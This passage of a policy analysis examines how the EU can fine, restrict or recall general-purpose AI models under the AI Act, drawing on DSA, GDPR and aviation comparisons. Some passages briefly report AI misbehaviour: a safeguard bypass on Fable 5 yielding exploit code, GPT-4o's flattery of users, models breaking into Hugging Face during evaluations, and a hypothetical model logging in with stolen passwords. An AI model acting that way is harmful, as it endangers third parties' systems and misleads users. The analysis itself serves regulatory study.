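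A company can stop daily payments by obeying the order, but it owes a fine for a past breach whatever it does next. An order backed by daily payments is therefore better suited than a fine to getting a fault corrected, even though the daily amount looks small at 5% of the day's turnover.

#### Whether model providers can face them

The text is less clear on whether the European Commission can impose periodic penalty payments on providers of GPAI models. The opening sentence of Article 101 allows the Commission to impose "fines", but the passage on setting the amount refers to "the fine or periodic penalty payment". The Commission repeats the phrase in the articles on time limits in Regulation 2026/1755, its procedural rules for these cases. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the rules, mention only fines.

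The Commission probably cannot impose periodic payments under Article 101. The article sets no ceiling for such payments and does not list what the Commission could use them to enforce, whereas Article 75c does both. Lawmakers left Article 101 unchanged when they amended the Act's penalty rules in July 2026. The Commission also cannot create the sanction through procedural rules, because Article 101 only empowers it to regulate proceedings for decisions that the article already allows. It could argue that lawmakers would not have mentioned periodic payments if it could never impose any, but the phrase is probably left over from another EU law that provides for both fines and periodic payments. No court has ruled on the question.

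If this reading is right, a model provider that refuses a requested measure faces a single fine. Suppose the Commission asks the provider of the bookkeeping model to block logins with passwords the model was not given, and the provider refuses. The Commission can open proceedings and eventually impose a fine, but the fine does not grow if the provider keeps refusing. To fine the provider again, the Commission would have to begin a second case, and the provider could dispute whether the Commission may fine the same refusal twice.

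The AI Office could try to put pressure on the provider through the provider's chatbot, which counts as an AI system. This approach would work for breaches of the rules on systems, such as the ban on certain practices or the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. But the duties to assess systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents apply to the provider of the model, and the Commission enforces them separately. Under the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, the office also should not use a more general power to get around the limits on one of its new powers.

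#### The October 2026 draft

The Commission still needs detailed rules for the new procedure. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that it published a draft on 12 October 2026. The draft covers access to the evidence, business secrets, and how long the Commission has to impose and collect a fine. It closely follows the rules for model providers. The time limits for fines are the same, and six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year period. Companies may see the file only through outside advisers.

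The Commission invited comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. They were still a draft on 19 November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) appeared. The institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, broadly supports the time limits and the safeguards on access to the file. It wants better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and deadlines that treat the parties equally. The final text may well differ from the draft, as happened with the rules for model providers.

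Article 75c itself already gives the AI Office its powers over systems. Without the detailed rules, though, a fined company could more easily complain that it did not know on what terms it could see the evidence.

### Fines under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has not yet fined any provider under Article 101. Its most similar experience is with the Digital Services Act (DSA), under which it supervises the largest online platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

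InSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report from December 2026, reports more than a dozen DSA proceedings since April 2023 and 20 preliminary findings of a breach. By then the Commission had fined three companies: the social network X (€120 million) and the Chinese online retailers Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). With a ceiling of 6% of worldwide turnover, these would be the maximum fines for companies with turnovers of about €2 billion, €3.3 billion and €9.2 billion. If a company's turnover was higher, its fine was below the maximum.

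A case against Meta shows how long such proceedings can last. The Commission opened it in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram about 31 months later, on 3 December 2026. The Commission's preliminary view was that millions of deceptive advertisements had reached people in the EU and that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. Meta may now read the file and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. The Associated Press reports that Meta "firmly" rejects the findings.

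The maximum fine in the Meta case is more than $12 billion. All DSA fines so far total €870 million, or about $1 billion.

If an AI case took as long, and the Commission opened proceedings in January 2027, it would send its preliminary findings in late summer 2029. Developers replace their best models much faster than that, so the provider would probably have withdrawn the model by then. But one case against a very large company is a weak basis for a forecast, and some AI cases should be simpler. The Commission can see for itself whether a provider has published a training summary, while proving that a provider negligently misjudged a systemic risk would take far longer.

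Critics accuse the Commission of hesitating too much. The Commission answers that its decisions have to stand up in court and that it aims to improve online services. It did end another case against Meta on 30 November 2026 after the company made concessions, including a promise to make illegal content easier to report. The Commission will probably treat AI providers the same way, since it already prefers dialogue with them. A provider may reasonably conclude that it can avoid a fine by making concessions late in the case, after earning money from the breach for several years.

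### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI, a developer of general-purpose models, €15 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, rather than the AI Act. A court annulled the fine less than a year and a half later.

The case began with a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. The authority started its inquiry on its own initiative after press reports, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* dates the start of the investigation to 30 March. The authority decided the case on 2 November 2024, 19 months later.

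According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026), Italy's data protection authority found that OpenAI had not reported a data breach within 72 hours, had trained ChatGPT on personal data without a valid legal basis, had not informed people properly, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered the company to run an information campaign in the Italian media. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million fine was at most three quarters of the maximum. OpenAI nevertheless called it excessive and far above its revenue in Italy at the time.

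The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, heard OpenAI's challenge. It suspended the fine on 21 March 2025, so OpenAI did not have to pay while it waited for the judgment, and annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. The affair had lasted almost three years. Reuters' *Un tribunal italien annule l'amende de 15 millions d'euros* reported that the court gave no immediate explanation. The day after the judgment, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described it as overturning the substance of the authority's decision.

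That turned out to be wrong when the court's reasons became available on 28 May. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026), the ruling depended almost entirely on one procedural point. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024. On 15 February, according to Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy*, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Rome court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish authority.

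The court therefore never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The judgment is consistent with the title's suggestion that companies exploit the rules, but also with a simpler explanation, that OpenAI set up a European base, as many American companies do, and the authority did not adapt its case in time.

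A GPAI provider could not use the same argument against the Commission, the only authority supervising GPAI models in the EU. The provider could still challenge a fine on other procedural grounds, for example that the Commission withheld evidence or allowed too little time to reply. It could also repeat the argument that the Act does not cover models in testing. If a court agreed, it would not need to decide whether the tests had been safe.

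### Review by the Court of Justice

A provider can challenge an Article 101 fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over it. The court can confirm the decision, annul it, or set a different amount. That amount may be higher, so a provider that appeals a modest fine takes some risk.

An appeal does not automatically suspend payment, so the provider has to ask the court to suspend the fine, as OpenAI successfully did in Rome. Courts can uphold large EU fines, but appeals take a long time. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice upheld a competition fine of €4.1 billion against Google over its Android operating system, according to the Italian legal bulletin *Diritto e nuove tecnologie* (2026).

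Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it. Each step it takes to enforce payment restarts the five years, and there is no overall limit like the ten-year limit on imposing a fine. The period also pauses while a court has suspended enforcement or the Commission has given the provider more time to pay. A provider with money or customers in the EU therefore has little chance of avoiding payment by waiting for the debt to expire.

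## Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

A provider that pays a fine can keep selling the model that led to it, but Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission's online text as of 27 July 2026, sets no maximum duration for these measures and no procedure for lifting them.

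The Commission had very probably not used any of these powers by late November 2026. The best evidence of how they would work comes from the Act's definitions and from a few occasions when another authority or the developer interrupted a model.

### What the provider would have to do

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are finished products, but not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply. Recalling it means getting it back from customers, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, withdrawal would stop new supply, and recall would also end use by existing customers.

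The AI Act does not define "restrict", but it does define "making available on the market". According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an unofficial annotated copy, the phrase means supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A restriction would limit that supply, for example to business customers who agree to monitoring.

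#### Models on the provider's own computers

Most customers of the large providers use the model over the internet, on computers the provider owns or rents, so the provider can change or end the service within hours. The model in the bookkeeping example logs in to other firms' servers with passwords it finds in customers' files. Under a restriction, its provider might stop EU customers from using it as an agent but still let them draft letters with it. Under a withdrawal, the provider would accept no new EU customers, and under a recall it would cut off existing ones too. The difference between withdrawal and recall is small here, because serving an existing customer for another month is arguably new supply.

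These measures do not fully protect people in the EU. A provider can recognise most European customers by their billing address or internet connection, but some will use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. A larger problem is that the measures only cover supply on the EU market. If a customer in Brazil runs the same model, and the model uses a stolen password to enter a server in Portugal, even a perfect European recall would not protect the server's owner.

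#### Models inside other firms' products

A restriction could let existing products keep using the model while the provider refuses new ones. A withdrawal would go further, and a recall would disable the bookkeeping assistant the same day unless its maker could switch to another model. To switch, the maker would have to adapt its instructions to the new model and test again whether the assistant calculates tax correctly. The maker's customers, who have done nothing wrong, may have a tax return due that week.

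CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer and internet companies, warned that interim measures against a model could affect a broad range of applications that depend on it. Its members have an interest in weak powers, but the warning is correct and applies equally to a recall under Article 93. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) gives the example of advertising campaigns that depend on another company's model. The Commission could give a few weeks' notice, which would help the firms that rely on the model but leave the danger in place during that time.

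Some firms get the model through a cloud company, which then has to act as well. A firm outside the EU might also keep selling Europeans a product that contains the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a firm that builds the model into a product for that market counts as the model's provider. The Commission could then pursue that firm, if it could find it.

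#### Models that anyone can download

Recalling a model is difficult once its provider has published the weights, because the provider doesn't know who has the files and can't disable them remotely. Common open licences, such as Apache 2.0, are also irrevocable, so the provider may have no legal right to demand that users stop. In its objection to the Commission's rules on access to hosting infrastructure, BSA (2026), which lobbies for business software companies, points out that such a model may be running in thousands of deployments across the EU while the original provider no longer hosts it.

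To withdraw a model, the provider can still delete the official download page, ask hosting sites to remove their copies, and stop publishing updates. These steps would slow the spread of a model released last week but do little about one that people have been copying and modifying for a year.

The authorities could instead act against the products built on the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI agents, quotes the Act's rule that national market surveillance authorities must take provisional measures against an AI system whose operator fails to correct it in time. They can prohibit, withdraw or recall the system. This works against a company that sells a product under its own name, but hardly against a criminal who runs the model on a rented computer.

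#### Models in use inside the provider's company

A developer may use its newest model to write code or run experiments before any customer can buy it. Whether the Act's duties apply depends partly on whether the model counts as "placed on the market". According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts if its provider integrates it into its own AI system and sells that system or puts it into service. A model without systemic risk is exempt if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

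The most capable models can probably fall under the Act even when only the developer's staff use them. But Article 93(1)(c) gives the Commission as little power over such use as it does over models still in testing. The Commission could argue that a recall includes taking a model out of service at the developer's offices. If those offices are in California, it would have to explain how this relates to the EU market.

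### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission's rules for evaluations and fining cases, gives it a quicker route. Before it opens proceedings, it may order interim measures against a model provider, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". Two conditions apply:

- There must be urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers.
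- The Commission must make a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that on the evidence so far the provider appears to have broken the Act.

Danger alone is therefore not enough. If the bookkeeping model began to alter payment instructions in hundreds of companies' accounts, the Commission could probably establish urgency within a day, but it would also have to identify a duty that the provider seemed to have neglected, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks. That duty is so broad that the Commission would usually find an apparent breach, though a provider with good records of its tests could contest the finding. An aviation authority has an easier task in one respect, because an airline that seriously endangers flight has usually broken a specific rule about maintenance or crews.

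Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) strongly supported the power in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, arguing that a model's failures can spread rapidly to the firms and people who use it. He wanted the final text to confirm that interim measures also apply to models already on the market. That is the better reading, since "making available" covers continuing supply as well as the first sale. He also called it arbitrary that the power ends when proceedings begin, because investigating a complex model may take a long time, but the Commission kept that limit.

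The regulation does not require the Commission to set an end date for an interim order. In EU competition law such orders must apply for a specified period, which the Commission can renew.

In competition law, even an urgent order can take months. In June 2026, about six months after opening the case, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp's interface for businesses within five working days. *A rare show of force*, a commentary by the law firm Houthoff, describes the power to issue such orders as "historically dormant" and this order as a sign that the Commission will act swiftly in emerging technology sectors. The order was swift for a competition case, but EASA took only about a week to suspend Pakistan International Airlines' authorisation.

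### Can an implementing regulation create this power?

Regulation 2026/1755 is an implementing act. The Commission adopts such acts to carry out laws passed by the European Parliament and the Council, and they can only do what those laws authorise. During the consultation, CCIA Europe asked for Article 5(3) to be deleted, arguing that it goes beyond the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance regulation because these grant interim powers only for AI systems.

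The wording strongly supports this objection. The regulation's preamble names two authorising clauses, Article 92(6) on evaluations and Article 101(6) on proceedings that may lead to a fine. Keeping a model off the market is not an evaluation. It is also not a step in fining proceedings, since Article 5(3) applies only before those proceedings open. Article 93, which covers taking models off the market, has no clause authorising implementing rules. In 2014 the Court of Justice held in *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13) that an implementing act may not amend or supplement the law it is based on.

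Lawmakers have also granted the power expressly when they wanted to. The EU's main competition regulation and the Digital Services Act both provide for interim measures.

The Commission has arguments too. The AI Act's recital on enforcement, as Springlex reproduces it, describes duties as enforceable "inter alia" (among other things) through requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the list may be open. In *Camera Care* (1980) the Court accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, even though the regulation of the time did not mention them, because the power to end an infringement would otherwise be ineffective. The Commission could make the same argument about its power over models. But the underlying power in *Camera Care* was to give orders, whereas Article 93 provides for requests. A recital also cannot create a power on its own.

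Other commentary on the draft mostly did not address the question. *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS, lists the power without questioning its legal basis. BSA complained that another provision, on disabling access logs, had no basis in the Act, but did not object to interim measures.

On balance, a provider would have a good chance of getting a court to annul an order based on Article 5(3) alone. The Commission can largely avoid this risk by using Article 93(1)(c) instead, which it may do before opening proceedings and without first finding an infringement.

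CCIA Europe's complaint that providers have no right to be heard is weaker, because Article 94 of the Act already gives them a right to comment. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure. The Commission would be unwise to assume that Article 5(3) frees it from this duty. The final text does not require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk, which CCIA Europe had also asked for.

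### Can the Commission punish a provider that disobeys?

*The Law of Stop* notes that the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a measure requested under Article 93. But ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* does not list disobeying an interim order as a punishable act.

The Commission could try to fit the order into the list in two ways. It could call the disobedience an infringement of "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", but "this Regulation" is the AI Act, and the order comes from a different regulation. Or it could treat the order as a request under Article 93, which is plausible if the order itself cites Article 93 and meets its conditions, but hard to justify if the Commission adds the reference afterwards. EU law requires penalties to have a clear legal basis, so a court is unlikely to fill the gap by analogy. The Digital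 Services Act, by contrast, expressly makes disobeying an interim order punishable.

Neither CCIA Europe nor Uuk discusses this gap in their comments on interim measures, though Uuk asked the Commission to add the missing rules on periodic penalty payments.

A provider that ignored an interim order would still risk a fine if the Commission later proved the infringement it had provisionally found. The fine would be for that infringement, and continuing despite the order would make the breach look deliberate. If there turned out to be no infringement, the provider would probably owe nothing. The simplest solution is to write every urgent order as a request under Article 93(1)(c) and cite the interim power only as an additional basis.

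### Interruptions in practice

#### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

On 30 March 2023, before the AI Act existed, the Italian data protection authority (the Garante) used its power under the GDPR to limit OpenAI's processing of personal data. The limit applied immediately to the data of people in Italy. The Garante later fined OpenAI on largely the same grounds, including the lack of an age check.

The order did not require OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, but OpenAI could not serve Italians without processing their data, so it blocked the service in Italy the next day and refunded subscribers. On 11 April the Garante listed the corrections it wanted, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI published more information, gave Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after OpenAI had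 blocked it.

The Italian measure against ChatGPT resembled a suspension in aviation, with a list of faults and a return to service after they were corrected. But it applied to only one product, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also ran on an OpenAI model, remained available in Italy throughout. If the danger had come from the model's capabilities, blocking ChatGPT would have removed only one way to access the model.

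#### DeepSeek in Italy, 2025

The Garante used the same power against the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 January 2025. Two days earlier it had asked the companies behind the service what personal data they collected and where they kept it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer insufficient, limited the processing of Italian users' data with immediate effect and opened an investigation.

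By then the DeepSeek app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. The main difference between the two cases is that OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back and negotiated corrections within a month, while DeepSeek denied that the authority had jurisdiction over it. DeepSeek reached no comparable settlement in the weeks after the order.

DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, under a licence that let anyone use them. An Italian company could download R1 and run it on its own computers without sending any data to China. The Garante was concerned with what DeepSeek did with people's data, so it had no reason to object to that. But those copies would have been the main problem for a regulator worried about what the model can do.

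#### Claude Fable 5, 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Fable 5 was a general release with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 was a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the release. It prohibited access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign-national employees.

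Anthropic switched both models off for everyone worldwide, although the order was only a partial restriction. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

Anthropic attributes the shutdown to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the shutdown removed very little danger. But this is the regulated firm's own defence, and Anthropic says the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

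The Estonian technology site am.ee reports in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* that Fable 5 sessions in progress ended with an error and requests from other firms' software stopped working. New sessions went to the user's default model or to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic advised firms that had built on Fable 5 to move to another model. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a commercial model, and that the same standard could halt new releases across the industry. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI and online safety, said the interruption had also affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty.

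On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, and access resumed on 1 July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days and names the Department of Commerce as the source of the order. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* also reports that the department lifted the order.

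Before the controls ended, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Government testers examined the safeguards. This sequence of restriction, remedy and check resembles what an airline goes through after a level 1 finding, although there was no published rule on how serious a bypass must be to justify restrictions. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

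The case is a weaker guide to recalling an established model, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and the older models remained available. Losing a model for nineteen days after thousands of products had relied on it for a year would disrupt customers far more. The EU also had no part in the decision, and its enforcement powers over models did not start until August.

#### Developers' own decisions

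Anthropic had already chosen to release Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, because it judged the model better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. This restriction was much like those that Article 93(1)(c) allows, but Anthropic chose the partners and could have widened access whenever it liked.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later. It could do this quickly because it ran the model itself and still had the older version. A developer with only one version on the market, or one that had published the weights, would have had a harder choice.

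### Comparison with an airline's certificate

| Measure | Speed | Partial use | Return to service | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation of a certificate | At once | One aircraft, route or approval | When the authority accepts the correction | Airline |
| Suspension of a certificate | At once | Whole certificate or part of it | When the authority accepts the correction | Airline; the licensing authority must also act |
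| Restriction of a model | Hours, if the provider runs it | One feature or group of users, if the provider can separate them | No set procedure | Provider |
| Withdrawal of a model | Hours, or longer through cloud companies and download sites | One version or sales channel | No set procedure | Provider, cloud companies, hosting sites |
| Recall of a model | Hours, if the provider runs it; perhaps never for downloaded copies | Customer by customer, at least in theory | Easy technically, but customers may have left | Provider and everyone who has a copy |

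Once the Commission has decided, a provider can switch off a model that runs on its own computers about as fast as an airline can cancel its flights. Reaching that decision takes longer, because the Commission has no duty to act at once, whereas an aviation authority must do so after a level 1 finding.

Switching a hosted model back on is easier than restarting an airline, which may have lost its crews and aircraft leases during a long suspension. But the legal conditions for resuming are less clear for a model provider. An airline knows that it has to correct a particular finding to the authority's satisfaction, while Article 93 does not specify what a provider must show, or to whom, before it can sell the model again. The Commission could put such conditions in its request, as the Garante did for ChatGPT, and a provider should insist that it do so.

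Partial measures depend on whether the regulated firm can distinguish what is restricted from what is not. Aircraft have registration numbers, so an authority can ground six turboprops and leave 20 jets flying. OpenAI could block access from one country in 2023, but Anthropic could not separate users by nationality in 2026. A model also has no separate part that produces only the dangerous answers. The provider can block a feature or screen requests, but either measure will miss some dangerous uses and stop some harmless ones.

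The greatest difference is that the Commission has to get the provider to act, while an aviation authority can ground an airline by suspending its certificate. The airline's flights then become unlawful without any further decision, and an aircraft that takes off anyway is easy to see. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on how the AI Act applies to such agents, notes that if a provider refuses to act, coercive measures on a member state's territory require coordination with national authorities. These authorities can seize a server in Dublin or Frankfurt but can do little about one in Virginia, and nobody can recall copies of a model whose owners are unknown.

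## Which sanctions are credible without a licence

A sanction influences a firm in advance only if the firm expects the regulator to carry it out. Airlines can look at decades of groundings and suspensions to decide what to expect. Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have much less to go on, because the European Commission has had its powers over them only since August 2026 and has so far mostly asked questions. They can still judge each threat by four tests:

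- Power: the regulator has the legal authority and the practical means to impose the sanction.
- Time: it can act before the harm has happened or the breach has paid off.
- Cost to others: it can accept what the sanction does to customers, other firms and the wider economy.
- Defence in court: its decision would survive an appeal.

A threat can be weak if it fails just one test. An authority has the power to ground a country's largest airline within a day and could defend the decision in court, but it may be unwilling to strand the passengers. A recall of a model that anyone can download might also hold up in court, but the provider could not carry it out.

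### When a sanction deters

The economist Gary Becker treated law-breaking as a calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). With an allowance for delay, a firm that cares only about money obeys a rule if

p × F × d > G

where p is the probability of the sanction, F is what it would cost the firm, d is a discount for delay (a number between 0 and 1), and G is the gain from the breach.

Suppose the provider of the bookkeeping model, which logs in to other firms' servers with passwords it finds, has a turnover of €20 billion. Proper controls would cost it €150 million in engineering and lost business. The maximum fine is €600 million, but the Commission would probably not impose the maximum for a first offence, so this example uses a fine of €300 million, payable in three years. At an interest rate of 10%, that is equivalent to paying about €225 million today.

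The provider pays only if the AI Office notices the breach (say 60%), the Commission opens proceedings (70%) and imposes a fine (80%), and the courts uphold it (90%). The probability of all four is about 30%, which makes the expected fine €68 million, less than half the cost of the controls. The controls would be worth their cost only if the provider put the chance of paying a fine at two in three or higher.

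With these invented numbers, uncertainty weakens the fine more than delay does. Waiting three years reduces its value by a quarter, while the four uncertain steps reduce it by 70%. If the provider's sales grow faster than 10% a year, delay may not weaken the threat at all, because the maximum fine rises with turnover.

For an airline the calculation is simpler. Suppose it saves €400,000 by skipping inspections on six turboprops that together earn €150,000 a day. If inspectors find out and raise a level 1 finding, the authority must restrict the aircraft at once, and after three days the airline has lost more than it saved. Even if the airline puts its chance of being caught at one in five, the expected loss from a two-week grounding is €420,000, which is still more than the saving.

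Firms do not decide everything by this calculation. Many obey rules because their customers, staff or investors expect it, and a provider may fear the publicity of a case more than the fine. The calculation also leaves out the people a breach harms. If a provider's model carries out an attack, even a fine large enough to make the provider regret it does not undo the harm to them.

### Mild measures and the threat behind them

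The AI Office prefers talking to punishing, and a well-known theory of regulation supports this up to a point. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid. Most cases should end at the wide base, with persuasion. Above it, in their example, come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally licence suspension and revocation. The regulator moves up when a firm refuses to cooperate and back down when the firm cooperates.

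Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when the regulator can also impose a severe sanction. A firm then has a reason to settle early, so the regulator seldom needs to use that sanction. They also warned that a regulator with only one drastic sanction is weak, because firms know it can't use that sanction for ordinary offences.

European aviation law fits Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid well, because a level 2 finding that an airline ignores is raised to level 1 and leads to a restriction. The AI Act provides the lower part of the pyramid, with dialogues, requests for information and fines. But a model provider has no licence, so the top two steps in their example, licence suspension and revocation, are missing. The nearest substitute is a recall, which for a popular model is the kind of drastic sanction they warned regulators would rarely be able to use.

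The British legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected in 2008 that moving up step by step may be wrong where a risk is catastrophic, and that the regulator may have to start near the top. Aviation enforcement allows this, because a serious enough breach counts as level 1 from the first day. The Commission may also skip steps, but the AI Act does not specify when it should.

### What happens when nobody acts

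Once an authority suspends an airline's air operator certificate (AOC), the airline may not fly, and it stays grounded without further action by the authority. Other organisations act on the suspension too. The licensing authority must suspend the operating licence. Airports and air traffic controllers have no reason to handle the airline's commercial flights, insurers usually make their cover depend on a valid certificate, and foreign states admit an airline because its home state has certified it.

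A model stays on sale if the Commission does nothing. A provider that neglects its safety duties is already breaking the law, but its customers, cloud companies and insurers have no official document showing this. The Commission has to gather the evidence, choose a measure, justify it and check that the provider has carried it out. Any delay in this process helps the provider, whereas delay hurts an airline that has been suspended.

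The burden of persuasion also differs. A suspended airline has to convince the authority that it has corrected the fault, whereas if an AI provider appeals, the Commission has to convince a court that it was right to intervene.

This argument has limits. An airline with a valid certificate also keeps flying until the authority acts, so the authority has to make one decision too. In the EU, an appeal does not automatically suspend either decision. The Commission could create a similar default for one provider by requesting a restriction that lasts until the provider shows that the fault is gone. But it would have to justify that restriction first, whereas an aviation authority with a level 1 finding is legally required to impose one.

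### How many days of lost sales equal a fine

A provider can compare a fine with exclusion from the EU by working out how long the exclusion would have to last to cost as much. Let T be its yearly worldwide turnover and s the share of T that comes from the EU. The maximum fine is 0.03 × T, and the provider earns s × T / 365 a day in the EU. Dividing the fine by the daily sales gives

days = 10.95 / s

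The 10.95 is the maximum fine in days of worldwide sales, rounded to 11 in the discussion of fines above. That fine equals about 110 days without EU sales if the EU accounts for 10% of turnover, 44 days if it accounts for a quarter, and 22 days if it accounts for half.

The formula leaves out several things, some of which make exclusion worse for the provider than calculated. Customers who switch to a rival during a ban may not come back, and firms that built products on the model may claim damages. For a fast-growing provider, the fine is also based on last year's turnover, while a ban stops sales at this year's higher level. If sales are now 3.5 times what they were in the year used for the fine, the 44 days shrink to about 12 or 13.

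Other omissions instead make the estimated loss too high. A provider that serves fewer customers needs less computing power. If that saves 40 cents on every euro of lost sales, exclusion costs 60 cents per euro, and the break-even point moves from 44 days to 73. The provider must still pay for staff and long data-centre leases, so these do not reduce the loss. A ban on one model would also cost less than a ban on all of them, because some customers would move to the provider's older models, as Anthropic's customers could during the Fable 5 shutdown.

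Suppose a conglomerate earns only 5% of its turnover from its models, and a quarter of that in the EU. If the Commission may base the fine on the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine equals 876 days of EU model revenue. Such a company has far more to fear from a fine than from a ban, unless the model also runs inside its search engine or social network.

### The Commission's sanctions under the four tests

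| Sanction | Power | Time | Cost to others | Defence in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for a false or missing answer | Yes | Perhaps a year | Very low | Good |
| Fine for breaking a duty | Yes | Probably two years or more | Low for users, but a risk of US tariffs | Good for a missing document, uncertain for safety duties |
| Binding commitment | Only if the provider offers one | Weeks or months | Low | Good |
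| Interim measure | Doubtful | Days in theory | High if many firms use the model | Weak |
| Restriction of one feature | Yes, if the provider can separate it | Weeks or months | Moderate | Fair, with good evidence |
| Recall of the whole model | Only for models the provider hosts | Months to decide, hours to carry out | Very high for an established model | Depends on the danger |

The times are estimates, since the Commission has not completed a case of any of these kinds under the AI Act.

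#### Fines for false or missing answers

A fine for misleading the AI Office is the most credible sanction overall. The Commission has to prove only that the answer was wrong and that the provider was at least negligent, not that a model is dangerous. It has pursued such conduct under other laws. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during the review of its WhatsApp takeover. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission has also reached a preliminary view that the online retailer Temu failed to answer several requests in an investigation under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which covers subsidies from non-EU governments.

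False answers are hard to detect. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs to find its three break-ins. The AI Office could hardly repeat such a search by asking questions. Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, told ECO that companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic had also had incidents. She added that several American states are investigating too. Their findings, or a whistleblower, might expose a false answer given in Brussels.

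A provider could also argue that the office had no right to ask about models in testing, but this defence is weaker if the model was already on sale. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was Sol, the company's flagship, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

#### Fines for breaking a duty

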